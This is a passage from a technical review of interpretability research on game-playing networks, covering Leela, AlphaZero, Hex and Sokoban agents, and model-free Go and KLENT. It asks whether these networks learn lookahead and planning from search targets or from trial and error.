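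Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe moves overrides the solution. To test this, they used the handwritten measures of king safety and threats from the Stockfish 8 engine to calculate how each layer's preferred moves would change them. The late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then weakened this preference by steering, which means adding a fixed direction to the activations while the network runs. They calculated the direction at layer 13 that makes the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. At the steering strength chosen on that set, it also recovered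 71.7% of the separate collection of forgotten puzzles. Random directions helped much less.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering only brings out answers the network had already found, because the same steering solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. Steering may partly work by making aggressive moves more likely in all positions, and such moves are correct much more often in puzzles than in ordinary games. When *Beyond Search-Imitation* trained BT4 further on puzzles alone, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. A preference for safety is probably correct in most of the positions that T82 learned from.

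### What the search would have answered

A search might also have preferred the safe move in these puzzles, in which case the network would be reproducing its teacher faithfully. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues reconstructed the training target in the late-2026 version of their paper. They ran Leela's self-play search on every puzzle, with the settings of the run that had generated T82's training data, and recorded the visit shares. For comparison, they did the same for 23,601 puzzles that T82 solves.

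| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average share of visits for the right move | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| Median probability at the final layer | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Median probability at layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Layer 13 closer to the target than the final layer | 77.5% | 7.3% |

The search would have chosen the right move in 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, so the training target was not the problem. It would have pushed the network strongly towards the solution if these positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did.

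The last row measures closeness by cross-entropy, the loss used to train the policy head. When a target puts nearly all its weight on one move, this loss depends almost entirely on the probability the network gives that move. On forgotten puzzles, the average loss is 1.72 at layer 13 and 2.22 at the final layer, so the last layer usually makes the answer worse by this measure.

The 77.5% figure needs some discounting because the researchers chose puzzles that the network gets wrong at the final layer but right at some earlier layer. This choice favours layer 13 in the comparison, just as choosing solved puzzles favours the final layer. The 93.1% figure doesn't depend on comparing layers, but it also comes from selected positions, in which T82 can already play the rest of the line. The search also appears to have used T82 as its guide, instead of the earlier network whose games T82 learned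 from, so its result is a close estimate of the original teacher's answer.

These puzzles are easy for a search. Leela's self-play settings count an untried move at the root as a certain win, so in practice every legal move gets at least one visit. After the sacrifice, the value head usually rates the solver's position highly. Its average estimate of the solver's winning chances rises from 21.6% before the move to 75.6% after it. With the normal playing settings, which lack that rule, the engine solves 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 8 positions, 92.0% with 128 and 97.8% with 800. A single step of real search, making the move and evaluating the result, often provides the information missing from the network's output.

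The reconstruction distinguishes the teacher's answer, the network's output, and the network's intermediate computations, which usually agree. In a forgotten puzzle, a middle layer agrees with the teacher but the output does not. If the position never came up in training, the network can't have copied the teacher in the crudest sense, by storing its answer and returning it. It must have worked out the move from more general knowledge, whether by lookahead or by patterns that carry over to new positions.

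The errors still fit a subtler version of the pattern explanation. They are concentrated in sacrifices, where the usual preference for safe moves is wrong, and a network that relies on learned regularities should fail in such exceptions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses a more direct test, giving unfamiliar positions to a transformer trained on Stockfish 17's moves. As its title indicates, it finds evidence that the network can combine familiar elements in new ways. If that holds for Leela too, it is evidence against Leela relying on a narrow stock of patterns, but a network can combine pieces and rules correctly without looking several plies ahead.

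None of this shows that lookahead would have developed without search. A network's failure to match its teacher in a rare position is evidence of how its training generalised, but it doesn't show which training the network needed. A network could learn to look ahead and still lose the result in its last layer under both the search-led and the speed-up explanations.

Continuing the training without the teacher does not settle the matter either, because the network has already been shaped by years of search results. *Beyond Search-Imitation* took BT4, which ranks the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it fails, and trained it for another 2,000 steps on self-play without any search. Puzzle accuracy rose by about one percentage point and playing strength by at most 17 Elo points. The improvement came from puzzles where BT4 already ranked the right move second or third, and the training recovered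 no solutions to which BT4 had given less than about 5% probability.

Sandmann and colleagues argue that a model without search could override its own solutions in the same way, because training to minimise average loss teaches habits that are right on average. That is plausible, but they explain only the habits and assume that the model can already compute the solutions those habits override.

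## Human game concepts in AlphaZero and where they came from

T82's training history can't show whether a skill appeared first in the search or in the network. AlphaZero is a better subject because DeepMind saved copies of its network throughout self-play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used these copies to find out when and in which layers the network began to represent concepts familiar to human players. They studied the network without search.

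In this study, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. The team took many of these functions from Stockfish 8, whose evaluation adds up handwritten scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a side still has both bishops. Then they calculated the concepts for positions from 100,000 human games, which AlphaZero had never trained on. They ran the saved networks on the same positions and trained a separate linear probe for each combination of concept, layer and stage of training. A penalty forced most of a probe's 16,384 weights to zero, so a probe could do well only if a small part of the layer was enough to predict the concept.

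Many of the probes predict poorly until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, or 3% of the way through. At later checkpoints, accuracy rises quickly through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers and then levels off. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), the longer first version of the paper, reports that from 64,000 steps on, a probe at layer 10 explains more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score. A second training run produced much the same curves. Some concepts don't follow this pattern. Probes never accurately predict the number of pawns on the same colour of square as the player's own bishop. Stockfish's score for threats is easiest to predict from an early layer and becomes harder to predict in later ones, perhaps because the network has already used it by then.

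All but a few of these concepts can be calculated from the board, which the network receives as input, so training made the information easier to extract rather than adding it. Explaining where the concepts came from therefore means identifying which part of the training made them useful to compute, and the answer may differ from one concept to another.

### What search could contribute to each concept

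Piece counts need no lookahead at all. A probe can read them from the raw input before any training. What the network has to learn is how much each piece is worth, and McGrath and colleagues tracked this by predicting the value head's output $v$ from a list of concept scores $c$:

$$v \approx \tanh(w^\top c + b).$$

The weights $w$ show how strongly each concept is associated with a high evaluation. Material and space already have some weight after 2,000 training steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces are close to those that beginners learn from books. This knowledge most likely comes from the game results that the value head trains on, though search also influenced those results.

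A position is labelled as a mate threat when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if it were their turn, so the label depends on a move that nobody has played. The probe's accuracy for this concept rises through all the layers instead of levelling off halfway, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that "some one-step planning is arguably encoded".

The search target depends directly on such threats. If the search tries an irrelevant pawn move for White that ignores the threat, it soon finds Black's mating reply and gives the pawn move few visits. In the 2021 version, McGrath and colleagues say that training on visit shares "indirectly pushes the policy network to predict the consequences of its actions". They add that the network seems to have learned at least one move of lookahead, instead of leaving it all to the search. The probe alone doesn't establish this, because a network could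 recognise many patterns, such as a queen next to a castled king with a bishop behind it, without following the mating move.

The rules of movement are an even clearer case of transfer. The policy head has 4,672 outputs, one for each move its encoding can express. Only a few dozen of these moves are legal in a typical position, and the illegal ones get no visits because the simulator never generates them. The network learns to put most of its probability on legal moves at the start of training, when all the stored games are still random. The target lists only the moves of the side to play, so the network has to learn about the opponent's possible moves less directly, but it does seem to learn about them. When the team split the activations into a small number of recurring components, without using human labels, one component in layer 3 appeared to count how many enemy pieces can move to each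 square.

King safety, space and mobility are harder to classify. Stockfish calculates them from the current board, for example by counting the attackers near a king, but they matter because of what may happen many moves later. Early in training, AlphaZero's search can't look that far ahead. With 30 legal moves in each position and nearly uniform priors, 800 simulations are too few to try every reply to every move. Once the network concentrates on three plausible moves per position, 363 of the 800 simulations are enough to cover every line to a depth of five plies.

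McGrath and colleagues use this link between priors and depth to explain the impression of their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, that AlphaZero had learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the team played saved versions of the program against each other from ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones, with 1,000 games for each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences fit Kramnik's impression but are small, and McGrath and colleagues call them circumstantial evidence.

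The value head's weights don't clearly show that the network learned short-range knowledge from search before long-range knowledge. The weight for threats, which covers immediate matters such as undefended pieces, increases substantially starting at about 32,000 training steps, but so do the weights for king safety and mobility. This is only an indirect test, because the value head isn't trained on visit shares.

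AlphaZero's search may also have shaped the network because it relies on the network's evaluations. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore such a capture because Stockfish keeps searching until a sequence of captures is over. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange and use the value head to score the position, so they suggest that the network had to learn to allow for the next capture. If so, the design of the search created a need for lookahead, but the value head would have learned it from game results.

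All of this evidence is correlational. A probe for one concept may be detecting another that usually accompanies it, and chess concepts are hard to separate by experiment. For instance, moving a queen that is pinned to its king out of danger exposes the king to check, so an experimenter can't change the queen's safety without also changing the king's.

### Search and network in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) compared a network that plays the board game Hex with its own search at each stage of training. This is the most direct test of whether a concept appears first in the network or in the search. McGrath and colleagues did not make this comparison.

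In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board with an unbroken chain. Stones never move or leave the board. Players learn standard patterns, the simplest of which is the bridge, where two stones of one colour have two empty cells between them and each cell touches both stones. If the opponent takes one of the cells, the player takes the other, so the stones are effectively connected.

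Lovering and colleagues tested nine concepts: seven useful patterns, such as the bridge, and two kinds of cell that are pointless to fill. They studied an AlphaZero-style program that another researcher had trained on a 9-by-9 board, using 21 copies saved at different stages of training. The program's network has eight layers, and its search examines 64 positions per move.

For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards per concept, some with the pattern and some without. A probe might succeed for reasons unrelated to Hex, so they trained a second one on the same boards with the cells rearranged by a fixed rule. The rearrangement keeps all the information but destroys the geometry. A concept's score is the difference in accuracy between the two probes.

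They also tested whether the program could use each concept, with 100 boards per concept. For the seven useful patterns, the opponent attacked the pattern and the program had to find the correct reply or lose. They ran this test on both the full search and the raw policy head. For the other two concepts, the program passed if it avoided the pointless cells for the rest of the game.

Performance on these tests improved about halfway through training, and the search's pass rate rose before the policy head's. Probe accuracy began to rise later than performance, taking the start of a rise as the first improvement of 5% over the starting level. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search seems to discover the concepts and that the network then learns them as it trains to match the search. They add that this order "need not have been the case", because the value head could have learned a concept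 from game results before the search used it.

### Whether the order shows that search was the teacher

All three explanations predict that the search will be ahead, so its lead doesn't show that the network learned these patterns from the search. The tests also favour the search. In the bridge test, the program's stones already connect to both edges, so the correct reply completes the chain and wins immediately. The search only has to try that move once for the rules to score it as a win. The search could therefore pass without any representation of a bridge, so "discovers concepts" somewhat overstates what it does.

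One possible reason the search failed at first is that the board offers too many moves to try. A chain across nine rows needs eight or nine stones, so two opposing chains leave more than 60 of the 81 cells empty. With a limit of 64 positions and nearly uniform priors, the search can barely try each move once. It probably needed better guidance from the network to find the winning reply reliably, so the improvement in the search may have started with an improvement in the network.

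Another measurement fits this account. Lovering and colleagues recorded how often the correct move scored at least one standard deviation above the average move, even if it was not the program's first choice. This share began to rise earlier than the pass rates. They define the measure for the outputs of both the search and the policy head, so it doesn't show which changed first. But if the policy head had begun to favour the right moves, the search would have visited them more often, which could have turned a slight preference in the network into a clear pass for the search. Lovering and colleagues call the early rise a sign of "pre-conceptual" information. They tested whether it came from learning which cells are neighbours, which this network has to learn, and found that the network learns this no earlier than the concepts.

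The network could also have learned first through its value head. The chess results give some support for this, because material affects AlphaZero's evaluations after 2,000 steps, while its choice of opening moves stays close to uniform until about 25,000. The value head could have learned from game results that extra pieces win, after which the search used those evaluations to win pieces and the policy head learned from the search. However, opening moves are a poor measure of what the policy head has learned, since they rarely win or lose anything immediately.

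The delay between behaviour and probe accuracy is even weaker evidence, because the two tests differ in sensitivity. To pass a behavioural test, the program only has to rank one move above the rest in a position where every other move loses. A probe has to recognise the pattern anywhere on the board, among random enemy stones, using a single linear rule, and it has to do clearly better than its control. The network could hold usable information in a form that such a probe misses. Testing the raw policy head can check this, because its only input is the network's activations. If it starts to pass the behavioural test before a probe detects the concept, the probe has missed information that the network already had.

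Lovering and colleagues say their results do not establish a causal relationship. They did not test whether failing to represent a pattern on a particular board leads to a mistake there. They also point out that on all the boards for useful patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain. A program could do fairly well by learning to interrupt such chains, whatever the pattern.

Even at the end of training, the program filled the two kinds of pointless cell in about a quarter of the tests, often when it was already winning. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a won game, so training gives the network no reason to learn to avoid it. This fits the idea that the network learns whatever its targets reward, but it doesn't separate the effects of the two targets, because neither the search nor the game result penalises these moves.

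### Concepts extracted from search lines

People had already named all the concepts in these studies. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) used AlphaZero's search to look for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack.

They began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each position they ran the search, took the line it judged best, and picked out several worse lines from the same tree. They then ran the network on every position along these lines and stored the activations from one of two late layers. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations after $t$ plies of the best line, and $z_t^-$ those at the same point in a worse one. The team looked for a sparse vector $v$, meaning one with few non-zero entries, such that

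$$v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^-$$

at every step. Such a vector stands for something that is more present along the good line than along the bad ones. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

A vector with 16,384 entries can easily fit the lines from a single position, and most vectors found this way will mean nothing in other positions. To filter these out, the team collected other positions where the same inequalities hold for each vector. They took an early copy of AlphaZero that agreed with the final network's first choice in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. They kept only the concepts that could be taught this way, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

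The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. The team compared the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those on the same number from grandmaster games, and kept a concept vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the AlphaZero set. This removed another 27.1%. The activations from AlphaZero's games also varied along more independent directions (8,269 compared with 7,857 in one layer), although the positions themselves were no more varied. Schut and colleagues treat the number of directions as a rough proxy for the number of concepts, which infers too much from a 5% difference.

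Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each got four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
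| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these counts give a standard error of at least about 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation. The gain would still be more than twice its error.

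A bigger problem is that no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this less likely for players who constantly look for unusual ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows how much of the knowledge was in the search. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, provoked Black into advancing the h-pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king. One of the lines that follow contains a queen sacrifice that works only because the pawn is on h6, and White would be lost otherwise. The grandmaster learned the idea from lines the search had calculated, and the puzzle's official solution was the move that the network and search chose together.

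The concept vectors have a similar limitation. They come from activations in positions that the search had already reached, so they show that the network can distinguish a good continuation from a bad one when it receives the positions in each. The method does not test whether the network represents the later plan from the first position alone.

The teaching step provides more evidence about the network itself, because both teacher and student used only their policy heads. Without search, the student learned to choose the teacher's moves in positions it had not trained on, so the teacher's policy head must contain what is needed to pick those moves. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student did as well on a concept as AlphaZero did after tens of thousands of steps of self-play, and in some cases up to 250,000. But the teacher had trained on the results of searches, so this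 is a second round of distillation and provides little evidence about what the network could have learned without the first.

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also contains causal evidence about the network without search. The team found a vector for each of several known strategic themes, with 100 test positions per theme, and added a small amount of it to the activations while the policy head chose a move. The policy head then solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The gain was largest for the vectors that had identified their theme most accurately on new positions. The network therefore uses some of these concepts to choose moves, whereas a probe might show only that it contains them. The experiment covers concepts that people had already labelled, and the evidence for the new ones still depends on the search that helped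 to find them.

### What the absence of human games rules out

Earlier work had found human concepts in image classifiers and language models, but those networks learned from data that people had produced or labelled. AlphaZero had no such data, so unlike a chess model trained on human games, it can't have learned king safety by imitating players who care about it.

The way AlphaZero's openings developed is also evidence against a hidden human source. At the start of training, the policy head gives White's 20 possible first moves nearly equal probability, which is 4.32 bits of uncertainty. Over a million steps, this falls to 2.86 bits on average. Recorded human games instead became more varied, from 0.33 bits before 1800, when players nearly always opened with the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits among top players by the end of the twentieth century. Separate training runs also settled on different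 defences to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, with one run giving the Berlin Defence a probability of 92.8% and another 5.5%. The curves for the concepts, by contrast, came out much the same when McGrath and colleagues repeated the training, so material, threats and king safety are probably useful to any strong player, human or not.

People chose which concepts to look for in AlphaZero, and Stockfish's programmers wrote many of the formulas that define them. Testing for a list of human concepts can confirm only the concepts on that list. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the components they found in the network's later layers.

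AlphaZero trained without human games, but its network could still have learned human concepts from the search. Training the network to predict the search's visit shares should encourage it to represent whatever determines them, although it can't have copied a concept like king safety directly, because the only chess knowledge built into the search is the rules. Search is a very plausible source for the concept of a mate threat, which determines the visit shares within two plies. It is a less plausible source for king safety, because the search seldom reaches the consequences of an unsafe king and has to rely on the value head, which learned from the results of games.

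As McGrath and colleagues write, none of these concepts were initially present in the network. AlphaZero as a whole can fairly be called self-taught, but its policy head was trained to match the results of a search in every training position.

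## Networks trained without search targets

Every board-game network examined so far learned from a search at some stage, so none can show whether lookahead would have developed without one. Networks that never learned from a search can show this, but their training may still depend on a model of the game. The training program can use the rules to generate the positions one move ahead, or it can supply moves chosen by people or engines that looked ahead. Learning is fully model-free only when the program does neither, and the best-studied network trained that way plays Sokoban.

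### Learning Sokoban by trial and error

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. Guez and colleagues trained agents on 900,000 computer-generated levels with four boxes each. An agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

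The agent has a policy output and a value output, as AlphaZero does. After each move, training changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$(g_t - v_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the move the agent made, $\pi_\theta(a_t)$ is the probability it gave that move, $v_\theta$ is the reward it expected from then on, and $g_t$ is an estimate of that reward based on what happened next. A move that turns out better than expected becomes more likely. The Sokoban simulator only carries out the chosen move. The agent never uses it to try alternatives or take a move back, so this is model-free learning in the strict sense.

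The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers stores a set of numbers for every square of the grid and updates them using the numbers at that square and the eight around it. The network keeps these numbers from one move to the next. In the most studied version, DRC(3,3), three layers run three times before each move, using the same weights every time. Guez and colleagues call each run a tick. They did not build in a planning algorithm, because they wanted to test whether standard components were enough for planning.

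After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the test levels, compared with 96% for a large feedforward ResNet and 84% for an agent that uses a learned simulator. DRC(3,3) also passed several behavioural tests of planning. When the experimenters forced it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. A version trained on just 10,000 levels did 6.5% worse on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with 33.5% for a smaller network of the same type.

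Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a larger DRC without search solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

### Reading and changing the agent's plans

Good behaviour on such tests could still come from a large stock of patterns. Bush and colleagues therefore probed the internal activations of a DRC(3,3) agent trained for 250 million steps. For each square, they tried to decode the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Either label could also be "never". These facts are not in the input, and the researchers could label them only after the agent had finished the level.

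Each probe was linear and used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. The probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes did from the raw input. Adding the neighbouring squares greatly improved predictions from the raw input but hardly improved those from the agent's activations. This suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the square concerned, and that the probe isn't working out the route itself.

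Across the whole board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues followed these routes from tick to tick. In one level, the agent's first plan takes a box down through a corridor to the nearest target, but a box in the corridor would stop the agent from getting to the other side. Within a few ticks, the plan switches to a longer route that works. The plans tend to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several parts growing at once.

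These are chosen examples, many of them from handmade levels, so they can't show how often the agent revises a plan in this way. In a second measurement, covering 1,000 levels, the experimenters made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. As the ticks went by, the plan decoded from its activations matched its later behaviour increasingly well. The agent also formed sensible plans in levels unlike any in training, including some where walls appeared partway through and some that contained no agent.

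To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues rewrote them. If $w_k$ is the probe's list of weights for a class such as "left" or "never", and $g$ is the list of activations at a square, the intervention is simply

$$g \leftarrow g + w_k.$$

The experimenters made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The experimenters added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

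| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route | Box's route, random vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size sometimes worked too, though their success varied widely, so part of the effect may come from simply disturbing the network. The intervention also marks the direction at the start of the long route, which could influence the next step without changing a longer plan.

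Another experiment avoids the second problem. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. If the agent immediately pushes the first box onto its target, it blocks the corridor and can't finish. The agent solved none of 200 such levels when it had to move right away, but solved the vast majority when it had time to stand still first. The experimenters then changed the activations to represent a single future step, in which the agent walks into the corridor across the target square. With this change in the second layer, the agent often moved the first box out of the way and solved the level without extra time.

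In Sokoban, the inserted step changed the earlier move as a planner would. Jenner and colleagues had no comparable result for Leela, where they could only damage the information about a future move.

Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose plans a probe decoded most accurately also gained most from extra time. This correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many things improve together early in training. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), a study of a separately trained DRC agent, reports that the benefit of extra time appeared within 70 million steps. After that, it kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the time there.

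Bush and colleagues describe their work as the first evidence from inside a model-free agent that such agents can learn to plan. They mention the Leela study as an exception among studies that look only for particular concepts, but say it found lookahead without investigating a wider capacity to plan. The difference in training matters here at least as much as the difference in what each team tested, because the Sokoban agent, unlike Leela, was never trained on search results.

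### How the agent builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the separately trained agent's mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The agent's three layers have 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these channels store planned movements and can be read without a probe. If a channel for "box moves right" is strongly active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there. Some channels cover the next few steps and others cover later ones, so the agent can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

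When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a chosen alternative action in 86.3% of attempts. Changing the channels that track the agent's own path worked in only 53.2%. The researchers say this rate was lower because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

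The network extends its plan through its convolution kernels, the small grids of weights that combine each square with its neighbours. If the channel for "box moves right" is active at one square, a kernel adds activation one square to the right, where the push would leave the box. Other kernels extend the plan backward from the targets. A third group allows turns, but its weights are smaller, so the plan turns mainly when it can't continue straight. At walls and other obstacles, the network adds negative values, which travel back along the route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then replace it.

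If two routes for the same box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the squares they share until only the stronger route stays active. When the researchers cut the connections between two such channels, both routes stayed active. This is closer to internal search than anything found in Leela, because the network represents two alternatives and selects one. The selection is crude, however, because the agent generally takes the route that connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shorter route, but only because shorter routes take fewer ticks to complete, and the researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer one.

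The kernels also at least partly meet the definition of a world model used here, because they contain information about where a box goes when the agent pushes it, and the network uses that information for prediction. Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model. They found the same kinds of kernel in four more agents trained from different random starting weights, so the kernels are probably not an accident of one training run. When they multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.4 as a further check, an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

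The description is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels. Much of their account of how routes compete also comes from levels built to show that competition. They go further than most in calling the agent a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained system that itself pursues a goal through some internal process of optimisation. The evidence for route-finding is strong, but competition between routes counts as pursuing a goal only on a broad reading of the term.

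### Differences between Sokoban and chess

The Sokoban results refute the general claim that networks learn to look ahead only when they are trained to predict search results. They don't show that a chess network would learn to look ahead without that training, because several features of the Sokoban case make lookahead easier to learn than it would be in chess.

A push moves a box to the next square, and a DRC layer connects each square to its immediate neighbours, so the network needs only a few local rules that apply everywhere on the board. Because it uses the same weights at every tick, it can extend a route by twenty squares by repeating a rule that extends it by one. A chess transformer like T82 has 15 layers with separate weights, and a rook can cross the whole board in one move. T82 also has no memory that would let it continue a calculation after the next move, whereas the Sokoban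 agent can develop its plan while it walks. Taufeeque and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the agent often pauses before acting and that its plan changes faster during those pauses.

The network doesn't have to repeat its layers within a move. Guez and colleagues trained a version with nine different layers that run once per move, though it still had memory between moves. It learned more slowly at first but ended up solving 94% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a ResNet trained on Sokoban, which is more relevant to Leela because a ResNet is a feedforward network. They also report preliminary probing results from a simplified version of Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

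The network design may also explain some of the behaviour that suggests planning. When Guez and colleagues trained two sizes of DRC to imitate an expert, the larger one generalised better to new levels, as it had when they trained by trial and error. Good generalisation may therefore reflect the network's structure as much as model-free training.

Sokoban also has no opponent, so a route that reaches the target is a solution. A line in chess works only if it succeeds against every good reply, and the kernels described so far don't handle replies. Finally, the Sokoban agent gets a reward whenever a box reaches a target, so it can learn short plans first and extend them later. A chess agent that learns only from game results gets no feedback until the game ends.

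### Go without tree search

Strong play in games with an opponent is possible without search targets. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, describe QZero, a Go program that learned from random play, without human games and without any search. Its single network estimates a value $q(a)$ for every point on the board and for passing. After a move, training shifts the estimate for that move towards

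$$r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\,q(a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and the sum is the result the opponent can expect from the next position. (The full formula also has a term that encourages varied play.) This is another form of the Bellman equation, but it uses only the position that the chosen move actually led to.

The program supplies some of the rules by blocking illegal moves and marking, in one input, the point where the ko rule forbids an immediate recapture. The network's only other inputs are the positions of the stones and whose turn it is. The reward depends partly on the margin of victory, so each game provides more information than a plain win or loss would.

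Training was hard to start because the network learned from its own estimates. In three attempts, its outputs collapsed to identical values and never recovered. Liu and Wang solved this by first training the network on the final results of games, after which all three attempts succeeded.

After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo points. They call this comparable to AlphaGo, by which they mean AlphaGo's network playing without search, at about 2,200. AlphaGo Zero's network, which learned from search, reaches 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. QZero used a tiny fraction of AlphaGo Zero's computing power and was still improving when measured. It is good evidence that trial and error can produce a strong amateur Go player, but its network is about 1,000 points weaker than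 the one trained on search targets, and that gap is too large for a fair comparison of the two.

### The same update with values from experience

A closer comparison comes from Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, KLENT, has a policy head and a head that estimates the value $q(a)$ of every move. From these it calculates a target for the policy head,

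$$\pi'(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q(a) + \beta \ln P(a)}{\alpha + \beta}\right),$$

where $P$ is the current policy, $\beta$ limits how far the target departs from it, and $\alpha$ keeps the target from becoming too certain. With $\alpha = 0$, this is the solution of the model-free method MPO. The policy head learns the target by cross-entropy, just as AlphaZero's policy head learns its visit shares.

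Grill and colleagues had shown that AlphaZero's visit shares approximately solve a similar problem, so KLENT keeps much of AlphaZero's update but changes where the values come from. For the earlier position with three moves, KLENT's settings of $\alpha = 0.03$ and $\beta = 0.1$ would give move B a target of 96%, while AlphaZero's formula gives 91%. The 96% target requires KLENT's network to already estimate B's value as 0.8. The network has to learn this value from played games, using a blend of the final result and its own estimates of later positions.

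Ota and colleagues compared KLENT with AlphaZero on five games: 9-by-9 Go, Hex, Othello, a 12-square version of shogi, and Gardner chess, which is played on a 5-by-5 board. All the programs used the same network design and learned by self-play without human games. The team measured training in simulator steps, counting steps inside a search as well as moves played. Playing without search, KLENT needed an average of 75 million training steps to win half its games against fixed opponents. Gumbel AlphaZero, a variant designed for short searches, needed 300 million.

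Most of the advantage came from Go, Hex and Othello. In Gardner chess, the programs learned about equally fast when they played without search. Ota and colleagues also took the networks after 800 million steps, added a search of 800 simulations to each, and compared them. The table gives their win rates against fixed opponents that used the same amount of search.

| Game | AlphaZero | Gumbel AlphaZero | KLENT |
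| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gardner chess | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 9-by-9 Go | 7% | 37% | 89% |
| Hex | 8% | 47% | 98% |
| Average of all five games | 32.2% | 53.6% | 77.2% |

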